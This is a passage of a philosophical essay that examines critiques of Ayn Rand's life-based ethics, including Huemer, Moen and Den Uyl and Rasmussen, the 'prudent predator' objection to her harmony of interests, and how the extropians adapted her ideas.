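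Survival is an attractive basis for values because it is a matter of fact. Whether water or poison keeps a person alive doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But Roderick Long, who compared Rand with Aristotle in *Reason and Value* (2000), argues along with Den Uyl and Rasmussen that survival is too narrow a basis for everything Rand wanted to defend. It is not obvious that people need art to stay alive, or that a dull job with a good salary puts them in danger. These critics think a virtue can be part of a good life as well as a means to one. Playing the slow movement, for example, is part of playing a sonata, whereas buying a piano is only a means to playing it.

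Mozes answered Long by comparing a living thing to a car. The cooling system doesn't turn the wheels, but without it the engine would eventually fail. Mozes argued that reason is the human engine, and that purpose, self-esteem and art keep it working. A person with an undemanding job can pay the bills and still slowly lose the ability to concentrate, which they will need when something goes wrong. Mozes would judge a way of life as we judge smoking, by what a person could reasonably expect from it and not by how it turns out for the idlers who live to ninety.

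This is a good reply to the charge that survival can justify only food and shelter, but it also turns much of Rand's ethics into predictions about health and longevity, which could be false. Kelley says that people "must" plan for a whole lifespan and satisfy their needs for friendship and beauty. Saint-André asks whether people who don't would die sooner, or even be more likely to. He suggests that if long life is the test, perhaps we should study the people who live longest and find out what they value. Saint-André doesn't go this far, but if those people turned out to be churchgoers with large families and no interest in independent thought, a survivalist would have to endorse their way of life.

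A harder case comes from *Atlas Shrugged*, where John Galt is ready to kill himself if his enemies torture Dagny Taggart to make him cooperate. Mozes argued that, given the values Galt had formed, survival had already become impossible for him. He added that character and values begin as means of staying alive and become part of what survival is for the person who has them. This seems true to how people experience their values, since most don't think of their friendships as ways to stay healthy. But if survival means continuing as the person one has become, it is no longer the plain biological fact that made it attractive as a standard of value.

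Rasmussen called the survivalist interpretation "most implausible" in Cato Unbound. He argued that every living thing lives as a particular kind of thing, so the ultimate end for a human being must be a human life. This reading gives Rand a richer morality but makes it harder to say what belongs in it. Mozes objected that Aristotelians who share the same foundations still disagree, for instance about how much material production matters to a good life, and can settle the dispute only by claiming to see the answer.

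Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, argues that Rand's use of the phrase "man qua man" requires her to have a test of which lives are proper to a rational being. If the test is survival, the phrase adds nothing to survival. If the test is what is proper to a rational being, it is circular, and if it is something else, life isn't the ultimate standard. Moen also finds an equivocation in the phrase. In one sense, people have to live as human beings, since anyone who tried to live as a snail or a bed bug would die. But Rand also recommends some human lives over others. Idlers and thieves live human lives too, so the fact that a person can't survive by living as a snail doesn't show what is wrong with theirs.

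Den Uyl and Rasmussen spent years defending Rand with Aristotle's help, but they now present their own theory, Individualistic Perfectionism, as distinct from Objectivist ethics. In *More Different Than You Think* (2024), they reject the claim of Roger Bissell, another writer on Rand, that the two theories are closer than they had argued. One point at issue is Bissell's statement that Rand is oriented "toward the actual, not the potential". This matters because Aristotelians usually explain flourishing as the fulfilment of natural human potentials. Den Uyl and Rasmussen's emphasis on the differences makes it harder to use their account of flourishing to fill in what Rand left out, though it doesn't show that either theory is false.

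On the survival reading, then, Rand can still claim that her argument is factual, but much of her morality still needs evidence. The flourishing reading lets her say directly that an idle or dishonest life is worse, but she has to start from a view of which human lives are good, which is part of what she promised to derive.

### Happiness as the purpose and life as the standard

Moen tries to defend Rand's conclusion on different grounds. He asks us to imagine a patient who can buy an anaesthetic for five dollars before an operation. Without it, the pain will be excruciating, but the staff will strap the patient down and the surgeon will wear earplugs, so the operation will go just as well, and the patient will suffer no lasting psychological harm. The patient obviously has a reason to buy the anaesthetic, although their survival doesn't depend on it. In another example, a condemned prisoner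 can choose between a lethal injection, which takes ten minutes, and crucifixion, which takes two days. Crucifixion is clearly the worse choice, even though the prisoner would live longer.

He concludes that value depends on being able to feel happiness and suffering. An indestructible robot with human emotions would have a reason not to burn down its house if the loss would make it sad. A robot that could be destroyed but felt nothing would have no reason to avoid destruction. If he is right, facing the alternative of life or death is neither necessary nor sufficient for having values.

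Moen nevertheless keeps life as the standard to reason by, with happiness as the purpose, just as an archer aims above the bull's-eye to hit it and someone who jogs for their health thinks about getting up the hill. Moen also uses Rand's warning about going by what pleases us. Suppose a man has learned to find homosexuality disgusting, and his best friend tells him he is gay. If the man follows his feelings, he may lose a good friend for no reason. If he thinks again, his feelings may eventually change and he will be happier.

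This makes the starting point much harder to opt out of. People may choose what to live for, but they don't choose that happiness is better for them than agony. Even the terrorist who hates life can suffer, so values still apply to him if he refuses to choose life. Moen admits that nobody can prove this to a being that didn't experience the difference, and that one can only draw attention to the experience.

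Aiming at life may not be the best way to be happy, and Moen treats whether it is as a question for psychology. In one of his own examples, a patient with two painless years left could buy a medicine that would add two or three months but cost three-quarters of their salary and make them constantly nauseous. Moen thinks they should refuse it if the poverty and nausea were bad enough, so life can be at most a general guide that gives way when it leads to misery. His final theory derives its "ought" from what happiness and suffering feel like, and it depends little on the long argument about plants, animals and the alternative of existence or non-existence.

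### The salmon that die after spawning

Pacific salmon hatch in fresh water, grow up in the ocean and return to rivers to breed. They stop feeding on the way upstream, their bodies deteriorate, and most die within days or weeks of spawning. A sockeye salmon fighting its way up a waterfall is a clear example of goal-directed action that doesn't serve the animal's own survival.

This is awkward for the claim that each organism's own life is its ultimate value. Huemer doesn't discuss salmon, but he gives the general reason such cases exist. Natural selection favours traits that spread an organism's genes, including the copies carried by relatives, and it favours survival only so far as survival helps spread them. If living things had an ultimate value set by biology, he argues, it would be the reproduction of genes. Referring only to the results of actions, as Rand does in her footnote, doesn't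 avoid the problem. The actions of living things result in offspring and body heat as well as survival, and a rock rolling downhill gains kinetic energy, but nobody thinks the rock values it.

One answer is to understand "life" broadly enough to include reproduction. Moen reads the biological theory that Rand favoured in this way, citing Binswanger's work on the subject. The salmon's run upstream is then part of its life, and spawning completes it. Rasmussen's point about living as a particular kind of thing leads to much the same conclusion. But the beneficiary is now the salmon's offspring, which it gives up its life for and will never meet. If serving one's life can include this, the facts of biology no longer favour egoism. They support a parent who gives up everything for the children as well as they support an egoist like John Galt.

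Another Objectivist strategy is to look for hidden benefits to survival. Mozes gave the example of the lion's mane, which seems merely decorative but protects the animal's head in fights. This strategy may work for some traits, but it won't work for the salmon, because the fish has no later stage of life in which a benefit could appear.

A better answer for Rand would be that her ethics is for beings that have to choose their goals. People can ask whether to follow their evolved drives, while a salmon can't ask whether to swim upstream. On this view, the plants and animals in her argument only help to explain where the concept of value comes from, and Nora has no duty to do what evolution favours, so she may have six children or none. The answer is reasonable, but it gives up the generalisation that every organism's own life is its ultimate value. Rand used that generalisation to support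 the claim that a person's own life is their ultimate value, and without it her argument depends almost entirely on the choice to live.

### From "good for me" to "good"

Huemer sets out Rand's argument in thirteen steps and finds eight flaws in it, the most serious of which concern her starting point and her egoism. She begins by asking to whom something is a value. Many of her opponents think that things can also be good without being good *for* anybody. Someone who says it is good that intelligent life exists on Earth, for example, may mean more than that it is good for them. Huemer complains that Rand merely asserts that nothing can be good in this way.

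Objectivists would call value without a valuer a stolen concept, a word used after removing what gave it meaning. Moen compares it to speaking of libraries without books or funerals without deaths. The philosopher G. E. Moore believed that a beautiful world would have value even if nobody was there to enjoy it, and in Rand's view he was making this mistake.

This is a serious reply to Moore, though it doesn't quite answer Huemer. Even if nothing would matter in a universe without living things, a stranger's pain could still be bad and give other people a reason to help. Its badness depends on there being a stranger who suffers, but not obviously on whether that suffering affects anybody else's life.

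Huemer's objection about egoism starts from the same distinction. Suppose Rand has shown that each person's life is the only thing that is ultimately good for that person. To conclude that people should serve only their own lives, she also needs the premise that people should always do whatever promotes their own good, which is more or less egoism itself. Huemer imagines an altruist who accepts everything before that premise and remains an altruist, but now thinks he should serve other people's lives instead of their pleasures.

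An Objectivist can reply that no premise is missing. As Moen notes, Rand defined "ought", "right" and "good" in terms of value, and for her a value is always a value to the one who acts. To say that Nora ought to do something just means that it serves her ultimate value. But then the step from "is" to "ought" rests on the definition. An altruist can accept Rand's definition and still ask, using different words, whether to spend Saturday on his own garden or on his sick neighbour's, even though he already knows which choice would be better for him.

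Huemer also accuses Rand of confusing what people value with what is valuable. By her opening definition, even the heroin user's high is a value. The charge is a little unfair because, as Moen points out, she had both a descriptive and a normative definition and meant to develop the second from the first. Life as the ultimate value was supposed to connect them by showing which of the things people pursue are good for them. So Huemer's objection depends on Nozick's, because Rand can't get from what people value to what is valuable unless she can show that life is the goal they ought to have.

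Rand also wrote that every human being is an end in himself, whom others may not sacrifice. Huemer asks whether she meant that each person's life is an end in itself absolutely or only for that person. If Smith's life is an end in itself absolutely, it is good and not merely good for Smith, so Jones may have a reason to promote it. If it is an end in itself only for Smith, Rand hasn't yet given Jones a reason not to use him, and she would have to find one in Jones's own interests.

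## Why a rational egoist is supposed to be no threat to others

Rand thought that Jones did have a reason not to use Smith, and that he could find it by thinking clearly about his own life. Her thesis, the harmony of rational interests, is that "there are no conflicts of interests among rational men". If she was right, anyone who understands his own good is a safe neighbour, but otherwise an egoist is safe only while it is in his interest not to harm others.

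### Two applicants for one job

Suppose Nora and a man called Victor apply for the same job with a firm of electricians, and the firm hires Nora. She seems to have gained at his expense. Rand took up a case like this in her August 1962 essay *The “Conflicts” of Men’s Interests* because students of Objectivism often asked about it. She answered under four headings: reality, context, responsibility and effort.

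By "reality" she meant that wanting something doesn't make it good for you. Victor's disappointment shows that he wanted the job, but not that it would have served his interests. "Context" means judging one's interests over a lifetime, and considering the means along with the end. Victor needs firms to work for, and Rand argued that a firm with only one applicant for its jobs would have to close. So he has an interest in the kind of competition he has just lost. "Responsibility" means finding out what a goal requires instead of leaving that to others. Rand told of an architect who described the refrigerators and tiled bathrooms he would like to give the poor of Puerto Rico. When she asked who would pay, he said that wasn't for him to worry about.

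Most of the argument depends on "effort". Rand held that people produce jobs and wealth, which do not exist in a fixed quantity, so Nora's success uses up nothing that belonged to Victor. He needs a job, but not this particular one. Hicks (2022), in *The Virtue of Selfishness by Ayn Rand*, presents her as disputing the common assumptions that resources are scarce and that human nature is destructive. On this view, a capable newcomer will probably produce more goods, whereas every newcomer would be a threat if people had to divide a fixed stock.

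This is a good argument against the idea that every gain is somebody's loss, but it doesn't show that rational interests never conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two further cases. The employer might pick the weaker candidate because he looks like a long-lost brother, or the candidates might be equally good and the firm might toss a coin. In the second case, Nora has a rational interest in heads and Victor in tails. Rand assumed a rational employer and did not discuss the coin toss. The encyclopedia suggests that she could have made the weaker claim that rational interests don't have to conflict, and it adds that no rights are at stake because neither applicant has a right to the job.

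The weaker claim would leave most of Rand's politics intact. But under it, two rational people can want something only one of them can have, so she would still have to explain why the loser shouldn't take it by force.

Rand limited the thesis to rational people in a free society, where, she said, one can avoid dealing with the irrational.

### Traders and victims

Rand's alternative to force is the trader principle, which holds that people should deal with one another only by voluntary exchange, "by mutual consent to mutual advantage". She applied it to friendship and love as well as business, since friends also give each other something each values.

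*The Place of the Non–Initiation of Force Principle in Ayn Rand's Philosophy* (Wright, 2019) explains why trade is supposed to be better for the trader, not just for everyone else. Nora can spend her days on wiring because other people grow food, make cable and fill teeth. The better they are at their work, the more she can get for an hour of her own. A larger and more varied economy also gives her more freedom to choose work that interests her. She therefore has a selfish reason to want other people to be capable and free.

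A robber takes what people have already made, but in Rand's view he also attacks the source of it. People produce things by forming judgements and acting on them, and a robber with a gun makes them act on his judgement instead. Wright distinguishes this from the familiar point that heavy taxes discourage work. Rand claimed that force interferes with thinking itself, so a person who lives by force weakens his victims' ability to think, which he depends on.

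Fraud has a similar weakness, because a swindler needs people who will not see through him. A character in *Atlas Shrugged* calls such a man a fool "whose source of values is the fools he succeeds in fooling". An honest electrician, by contrast, does better when her customers can tell good work from bad.

Trade gives an egoist a reason to value people who have something to offer, but the reason weakens when they have little. Rand described traders as independent equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a small child receives far more from its parents than it gives, and that it isn't clear how the principle of trade applies to a spouse whose severe disability brings more pain than pleasure. Rand allowed for voluntary charity towards people who cannot work, but their safety then depends on goodwill, which the argument about trade doesn't explain.

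### Your rights and mine

Rand's argument about rights covers everyone, including people with nothing to trade. In "Man's Rights" (1963), she called rights the "logical transition" from the principles that guide a person's own life to those that guide his dealings with others. She argued that because human beings live by reason, they have to be free to think, to act on their conclusions and to keep what they produce. The basic right is therefore the right to one's own life, which includes the freedom to do what sustaining it requires. It obliges other people only to leave one alone. Rand rejected proposed rights to a home or to medical care by asking "At whose expense?"

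The argument begins with what human beings need. If Jones says that he must be free because he lives by his mind, he has given an equally good reason for Smith, who is also human, to be free. Rand has John Galt make the point more sharply, arguing that anyone who declares people to be irrational animals and proposes to treat them that way can no longer claim to have reason on his side. According to Wright, she is accusing the advocate of force of leaving himself out of his own theory.

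This argument works against a Jones who wants to justify himself. But a burglar doesn't usually claim a right to the television he steals, and he can steal it while admitting that the owner has every right to it. Consistency requires Jones to agree that freedom is good for Smith in the same way it is good for Jones, but it doesn't give an egoist a reason to act for Smith's good. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the philosophers Eric Mack and Antony Flew, who argued that egoism and respect for rights are incompatible because a person's survival can sometimes require taking another's property or life.

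The encyclopedia also objects that egoism gives the wrong reason for leaving others alone. Rand would have to say that I shouldn't spitefully step on somebody's gouty toes because spite and injustice are bad for me. But stepping on his toes is unjust only because it hurts him. If it cured his gout, and I did it for that reason, I would have done nothing wrong. Similarly, even if a thief harms himself, that doesn't seem to be the main thing wrong with theft. This objection doesn't settle whether the thief does harm himself, and the claim that rational egoists are harmless depends on that.

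### Choosing not to think

If preying on others is against people's interests, Rand has to explain why so many do it. She says they choose not to think. This choice depends on what an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls the ability to raise or lower one's own mental alertness. A thief lowers his, much as Nora would if she put the unsafe joint out of her mind at five o'clock. Galt describes this as "inducing an inner fog to escape the responsibility of judgment". In Rand's account, the thief has avoided asking where the money comes from, or what would become of him if everyone did the same, rather than calculating that theft serves his interests.

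Honest mistakes are not evasion, and Biddle (2018), in *Understanding Rational Egoism*, adds that a rational person corrects a mistake after discovering it. Hank Rearden, the steelmaker in *Atlas Shrugged*, has a mistaken idea of honour, so he supports a family that exploits him. This idea does him great harm, but Rand does not present him as wicked.

Rand's view resembles an old one, which Plato attributed to Socrates, that nobody does wrong knowingly. If that is true, wrongdoing comes from ignorance, and teaching people what is good will make them good. But Rand thought a person must first choose to learn. Her wrongdoer may be ignorant, but only because he has refused to learn, and a teacher can't help a student who won't pay attention. High intelligence doesn't protect anyone either, since a clever person can use it to find excuses. When Rand called someone rational, she was praising how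 he used his mind, not how powerful it was.

Rand's position is still closer to Socrates' than it first appears. On her view, knowledge alone doesn't guarantee virtue, but it very nearly does when combined with the choice to live and a continued willingness to look at the facts. She left little room for someone who sees all the facts clearly, wants to live and robs people anyway. Wright reports that, on her account, those who live by force understand at some level that they are defying reality, and their deepest motive is to destroy because they do not really want to live.

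Rand added that the irrational cannot prosper for long. In "The Objectivist Ethics" she said that they reach their goals only "for the range of a moment", and cited any criminal or dictatorship as evidence. The historical record doesn't obviously support this. The Stanford Encyclopedia names the pharaohs, Stalin and Mao as rulers who survived by careful planning and a mixture of terror, myth and bribery. Stalin died in office at seventy-four, and Mao at eighty-two. It is also hard to believe that someone who works so hard to stay alive secretly wants to die.

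### The prudent predator

The prudent predator is a harder case for Rand than the dictator, who takes enormous risks. A prudent predator is an egoist who harms others only when it is safe and profitable, and trades honestly the rest of the time. Huemer (2004) devoted an article to the problem, *Egoism and Prudent Predation*.

Rand did not put her argument into symbols, but an inequality shows what it has to establish. Seizing something is better for the egoist than trading when

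G > T + (p × C)

G is how much more a person gains on one occasion by seizing than by dealing honestly. T is the value to him of the future trade he would lose by seizing, p is the chance of punishment, and C is the loss he would suffer if punished. The harmony of rational interests requires that G never exceed T + pC for a rational person in a free society.

Suppose Nora, now qualified, shares a workshop with Sam, a plumber who is about as strong, well off and well connected as she is. She could take his tools and sell them for $3,000. But she expects the customers he sends her to be worth $20,000 over the next few years. Only the two of them have keys, so he would suspect her and stop sending customers, even if he couldn't prove anything. She puts the chance of a conviction at one half and its cost, in fines and lost work, at $40,000. Her expected loss is therefore $20,000 plus half of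 $40,000, or $40,000. Even if the police did nothing, she would lose far more than she gained. Sam could work out the same thing about her tools. Rand's claim looks right for people like these, even if neither of them is kind.

A year later an old man hires Nora to check the wiring in his house before he emigrates. Under a floorboard she finds gold coins worth $20,000. They belonged to his late wife, and nobody else knows about them. If Nora hands them over, she will get his thanks. If she keeps them, she loses no trade, because he is leaving and nobody else will hear of it. She puts the chance of getting caught at 1%. A conviction would end her career and cost her, say, $300,000, so the expected cost is $3,000. Keeping the coins therefore leaves her about $17,000 better off on average. The chance of getting caught would have to be nearly 7% before handing them over became the better choice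 financially.

Nothing in this case is far-fetched. The goods were produced, not found in nature, both people live in a free society, and Nora knows exactly what she is doing. Unlike in the workshop, the victim now can't notice the loss, can't retaliate and has no more business to offer.

### Principles, self-deception and power

Objectivists reply that Nora is wrong to make the calculation at all. Wright explains that, for Rand, nobody can tell how an act will affect a whole life by looking at that act alone. People need principles that identify what human beings require in the long run, and they have to judge particular acts by those principles. Someone who reconsiders honesty whenever there is an opportunity to be dishonest is guessing each time rather than following a principle.

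Much of this is true. People estimate risks badly, particularly when they want something, and Nora's 1% may be wishful thinking. If the real figure is 10%, the expected punishment is $30,000 and the theft is a mistake. A rule against stealing protects her from her own optimism. If she took fifty such chances at 1% each, she would have about a 40% chance of getting caught at least once. But by then she might also have a million dollars' worth of coins, so the accumulated risk alone doesn't show that stealing is a mistake.

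The rule's value therefore depends on a fact about human beings, namely how badly they judge exceptions. "Never steal unless the owner cannot find out" is also a general principle, and logic alone doesn't favour "never steal" over it. An Objectivist may answer that people could not all live by the second rule. Wright says that we should frame moral principles for a society in which most people follow them, and consider free riders only afterwards. But Nora already lives among people who mostly follow them. The earlier Stanford entry calls it an "illicit move" to go from what man in general, imagined as alone in the world, must do to survive to what particular people need to do in a society full of producers. Rand herself wrote that looters survive by means of their victims, so she concedes that they can survive while there are victims.

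Another reply denies that the coins are a gain. In Rand's view, as Wright presents it, a thing's value to a person depends partly on how that person gets it, so assuming that stolen gold is good for Nora begs the question. This reply does rest on logic, or at least on a definition. If nothing can be a value unless its owner came by it morally, then G is zero in every theft. But stolen money pays for the same dental work as earned money, and Nora's teeth will be just as healthy. Wright adds that the real test is whether a way of life can sustain the person who lives it. That is again a question of fact, and the answer seems to be yes for someone who steals only once, and safely.

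Objectivists say more about how theft harms the thief's mind. Nora will have to avoid certain subjects and remember what she has told people. If she already believes in honesty, she will judge herself by it, and either think less of herself or invent an excuse that makes the next theft easier. Rand held that evasion never completely succeeds, because the evader is always at risk of recognizing the truth, and so lives in conflict and anxiety. On this view, a predator damages his grasp of reality, which is what he needs most to live.

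Many people who have kept a guilty secret will recognise some of this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia argues that such claims hold only "for the most part". Some people forget easily, don't examine themselves much or forgive themselves quickly. The encyclopedia suggests that Gail Wynand, the newspaper owner in Rand's *The Fountainhead*, is closer to Aristotle's vicious man, who doesn't notice his vice, than to her anxious evader. Nora can also deceive the old man without deceiving herself, since she can remember that she stole the coins. To reach Rand's conclusion, we have to add that lying to others eventually leads people to lie to themselves, which may be true of most human beings but isn't part of the meaning of theft.

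On the flourishing reading, an Objectivist can avoid these predictions by making integrity part of happiness. Nora is then worse off as soon as she pockets the coins, even if she feels no guilt. According to the encyclopedia, this defence is largely immune to counterexamples about successful wrongdoers. But it will not restrain anyone who has a different idea of happiness, as the predator presumably does.

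Rand's last defence is that predators depend on the "sanction of the victim", meaning that productive people put up with exploitation because they have accepted a morality of self-sacrifice. Wright argues that if they rejected this morality, they could easily make crime not worth committing, which in the terms of the inequality means raising p and C. That is a reasonable hope for people who, like Sam, can find out who robbed them and do something about it. But it offers little protection to the old man, who may be as proud of his virtue as any Randian hero and still not know about the coins.

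Rand knew that predators do most harm when their victims cannot resist. In "Man's Rights" she called the damage done by criminals "infinitesimal" compared with what governments have done, and explained that a government holds a legal monopoly on force against people whom the law has disarmed. She believed that a looting government also ruins itself eventually, because it destroys the producers it lives on. But that may take several generations, and an egoistic ruler needs the loot to last only for his lifetime.

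## What the extropians took from Rand and what they changed

Many extropians seem to have admired Galt and shared his politics after reading *Atlas Shrugged*, largely without working through Rand's argument that values derive from life. They found in Rand a defence of reason, ambition and free markets, and some of them said so. But Max More, who wrote the movement's statement of principles, didn't build it on her axioms, and he put something other than life at its centre.

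### How strong the influence was

*Atlas Shrugged* was among the first ten recommended books in both version 2.6 of the Extropian Principles, which More posted to the e-mail list in July 1996, and version 3.0, from 1998. Krieger and colleagues told newcomers that those ten books covered the basics "pretty well". Neither list included any other book by Rand, and More recommended none of her essays, so a newcomer who followed his advice would have met her ethics only in Galt's speech in that very long novel. The 1998 list also included a book on self-esteem by her former partner Nathaniel Branden.

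The clearest testimony comes from Rongey (1996), an ordinary subscriber to the list who had spent the first 25 years of his life studying music. He wrote that he got his taste for self-determination and "spontaneous order" from Rand's two big novels. "Spontaneous order" was the extropians' term for arrangements that nobody designs, such as markets. Rongey also suspected that most people on the list were hostile to Rand.

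Journalists noticed the connection early. In March 1995 The Observer (1995) ran a cover story on the extropians, and a Canadian paper reprinted it a few days later. *Up, up and away* (McClellan, 1995) described a "theoretical mix" of Rand's ideas, those of the economist Friedrich Hayek, Nietzsche, chaos theory, comic books and cryonics. The Extropy Institute then had about 360 paid members. In an account that doesn't mention Rand, More told McClellan that he had come to his views as a boy in Bristol through the X-Men, science fiction, anarchism, libertarianism and life extension, which all seemed to him to be about overcoming limits.

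Goertzel thought it "not too inaccurate" to describe More's creed as a mix of Rand's anti-statist individualism and a Nietzschean attitude to morals, held together by an interest in future technology. If he was right, More took his politics from Rand but his ethics from Nietzsche, even though Rand's ethics is the part of her thought that matters most for the idea that a rational mind would be benign.

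The main scholarly account is Ben Murnane's *Ayn Rand and the Posthuman* (2018). It starts from two ideas of what might come after the human being. One is the cyborg, which the theorist Donna Haraway uses for socialist ends, and the other is the transhuman of More and his successors, which Murnane places in the individualist tradition. He argues that Rand's veneration of productive individuals and of capitalism strongly influenced extropianism, which he calls the earliest organised transhumanist movement. He says her work both resembles transhumanism and influenced transhumanists directly.

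Showing that Rand influenced the extropians directly takes more evidence than showing that their ideas resembled hers. Extropians could have learned to distrust the state from David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which was also among the first ten books, and the hero who surpasses ordinary humanity is in Nietzsche, whom More read for himself. But Rongey's statement and More's remarks about Rand show that she influenced at least some extropians directly. They also support Murnane's view that she mainly passed on an ideal of the capable individual and an argument for leaving such people free. Neither the ideal nor the argument depends on her claim that values arise from the alternative of life or death.

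### The quarrel over the reading list

In June 2002 a subscriber called Olga saw that the list's new guidelines again included Rand among the recommended authors. "Oh dear oh dear oh dear," she wrote. The Australian writer Damien Broderick repeated the phrase when another member asked why he didn't call himself an extropian. Broderick was familiar with these ideas, since More had recommended his book *The Spike* in 1998.

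More (2002) asked a critic of Rand which part of her philosophy he despised: her rationalism, her rejection of religion, her realism, her optimism or her defence of freedom. He described her optimism with her own phrase, a "benevolent universe", by which she meant a world where people can succeed if they understand it, not one that looks after them. More conceded that many Objectivists were rigid and unpleasant to argue with, and he put some of this down to Rand's own style. But he thought it unfair to reject her ideas because of her personality or her followers. More added that he would also list the early Karl Marx, for his thoughts on the liberation of the person, if he had read him.

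Broderick (2002) replied by quoting Olga's description of Rand's world as one "without children, without shades of grey". He would have preferred whatever was valid in Rand's ideas to be presented as philosophy or sociology rather than in what he called "agitprop comic strips". Max More mostly agreed with him about the shortcomings and was willing to consider a writer who expressed the best of Rand without them.

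Broderick then asked More which part of the Book of Mormon he despised, suggesting that perhaps it was the loyalty to family, the capitalist zeal, or the optimism of a faith in which every saint becomes a god. He meant that a list of attractive themes doesn't show that a book is sound. More called this "a well-aimed riposte" but thought he could answer it. He replied that the Book of Mormon was irrational at its root and Rand's thought wasn't. He deeply valued reason, realism, independence and integrity. He wrote that Rand had helped him, but that other books, not necessarily Objectivist ones, might do the job as well.

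More's reply only partly works. Rand certainly praised reason, but her thought is fundamentally sound only if her arguments succeed, and More didn't defend any of them here. His list of her merits also left out her derivation of values from life and her claim that each person should pursue his or her own interest. He was asking what Broderick disliked, so the omission doesn't prove that he rejected either idea, but it does suggest that he could explain his debt to her without them.

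Daniel Ust, posting as Technotranscendence (2002), supported More by listing values that *Atlas Shrugged* shares with extropianism, including productiveness, nonconformity and the preference for life over death. Ust didn't much like the novel, which he found too long and full of speeches. He argued that people can use part of Rand's system without accepting all of it, just as they can use Einstein's physics without his politics. This is fair if the parts are independent, but Rand thought that hers depended on one another.

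### Criticism in place of axioms

Rand began from axioms, such as "existence exists" and the axiom of identity, that each thing is what it is. More argued instead for pancritical rationalism in a paper he gave at the Extropy Institute's first conference in 1994. This position, which the philosopher William Warren Bartley had developed from the work of Karl Popper, holds that no belief is beyond criticism and that no belief needs a foundation.

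The position answers an ancient problem. Suppose Nora believes a wire is dead because her tester doesn't light up. She trusts the tester because it worked on a live socket this morning, and she trusts her memory of this morning for some further reason. Her reasons can go on forever, go round in a circle, or stop at something she has no reason for. Sceptics concluded that everyone takes something on faith, and some people went on to conclude that we may as well believe anything. More raised this worry himself, asking why, in that case, people shouldn't accept the Pope's proclamations.

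An Objectivist answers that the reasons stop at perception and the axioms, which are self-evident. Bartley answered that Nora never needed the chain. Her belief began as a guess, and she may keep it as long as it survives criticism. In their FAQ, which *Comments on the FAQ* (Technotranscendence, 1999) quoted at length, the extropians suggest asking whether an idea contradicts itself or the evidence of the senses, whether it solves the problem it was meant to solve, and whether a simpler idea would do as well.

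More had Objectivists in mind. The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *Dynamic Faith in Pancritical Rationalism*, quotes him as saying that they officially opposed dogma and told everyone to check their premises, yet ended up suffering from a "hardening of the orthodoxies". More blamed their belief that their system was complete and closed, saying they had declared some assumptions final and reasoned from them without going back to check them. More (2000) later made clear that he didn't mean all Objectivists, distinguishing the devotees of the "official Randians" from those who, like David Kelley, regarded Objectivism as open to revision.

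More also applied pancritical rationalism to itself. He allowed that somebody might one day show that even a pancritical rationalist has to exempt something from criticism, though he doubted it. Cannon suggested that we have to exempt our trust that our words and thoughts mean anything at all. He called this trust faith, but he meant only acting on one's best judgement while remaining open to correction. More recommended the same attitude under another name, so their disagreement seems to be largely about the word "faith".

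Ust made a stronger objection, that pancritical rationalists let foundations in "through the back door". Someone who claims that choosing the simpler theory is better than reading tea leaves, because simpler theories turn out to fit the facts, is trusting sense perception to report those facts. The method of guessing and criticising does not explain why perception deserves more trust than tea leaves. Ust also defended the axiom of identity on the usual Objectivist ground that denying it assumes it.

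A pancritical rationalist can reply that perception is open to criticism too, since people discover illusions by comparing one observation with another. That may be enough for any particular perception, but it's harder to see how anyone could criticise all of them at once. The two sides disagree less about logic than they seem to. The extropians treat the law of noncontradiction as a conjecture, but say we have to accept it because critical argument would be impossible without it. An Objectivist would say nearly the same thing and call the law an axiom.

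The difference matters more in ethics. People can argue without accepting that life is the ultimate value, so the claim can't be defended as noncontradiction can, as something every argument presupposes. An extropian could still hold it as a conjecture, but would then have to test it against the cases of the nun, the salmon and the patient who wants an anaesthetic, and be ready to give it up.

More didn't require extropians to share his theory of knowledge. Rongey had written that he couldn't accept it because it still seemed "vibrantly clear" to him that existence exists axiomatically. More (1996) answered that the Principles didn't mention the theory and that people could equally reach extropian conclusions by "the Objectivist axiomatic approach". That position was harder to maintain two years later, when More wrote in version 3.0 that no individual, book or single principle could serve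 as "the source or standard of truth" and referred readers to his 1994 paper. By 2001 Curt Adams, whom Technotranscendence (2001) quoted on the list, was describing pancritical rationalism as part of the Principles, though he added that they weren't a creed anyone had to swear to.

### Extropy in place of life

Version 2.6 defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. Extropianism was the philosophy that sought to increase it. One subscriber, Lyle Burkhead, asked what units anyone would measure extropy in. Rongey conceded that the definition was perhaps "a sales pitch for an attitude" and was happy to accept it as that.

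Burkhead also asked whether an extropian's ethics, and even his logic, would have to be whatever increased the eight quantities. He thought this was backwards, and that people should use philosophy to find out what the world is like before deciding what they should do. Rand had at least attempted to work in that order, while More's document begins with the goal. Rongey thought Burkhead was unfair, because the extropian goals include learning more about the world, which helps people correct their mistakes. That is a good reason to want more intelligence and information, whatever else one wants, but it doesn't show that anyone should pursue extropy for its own sake.

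Rand argued that life has a special position because nothing could be a value without it. Max More offered no matching argument for extropy in the Principles. In version 2.6 he wrote that extropians "choose their values and behavior reflectively", and in version 3.0 he asked them to determine their values for themselves. Rand held that people choose whether to live and that the facts then determine what living requires. He left much more to choice. He also presented the 1998 version as a statement of attitudes that extropians already shared, so he did not need to prove that everyone else ought to share them.

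The new standard also loosened the connection with egoism. A person who takes life as the standard can mean his own life, but extropy can increase anywhere, and the definition doesn't specify whose extropy counts. Suppose Nora could die saving a laboratory full of brilliant people. Under Rand's theory, she would at least start from her own life. Under a rule of increasing extropy, she might have to die, unless the rule covers only her own extropy. More may have had the individual in mind, since he subtitled his 1993 essay on self-transformation "Expanding Personal Extropy".

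Rand's standard was also hard to keep because it depends on what human beings are. She judged human conduct by what survival *qua man* requires, but More saw humanity as "a transitional stage" between animals and something better. Extropians hoped to redesign their bodies and perhaps to move their minds gradually into faster hardware. Someone deciding whether to do this can't find the answer by asking what human life requires, because she is deciding whether to go on living a human life. Rand's most general principle, that what a living being is determines what it ought to do, seems to offer no guidance to a being that can choose what to be.

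The extropians also wanted to abolish mortality, which was Rand's starting point. The posthumans of version 2.6 would be "potentially immortal". Unlike Rand's robot, they could still die in accidents and lose things they cared about. But the safer they became, the fewer of their decisions would affect their survival. They would still have to decide what to do with their time, and a standard that favours growth and new experience could help with that. This may be why people who hoped to live indefinitely wanted a goal beyond staying alive, though More didn't argue for extropy in this way.

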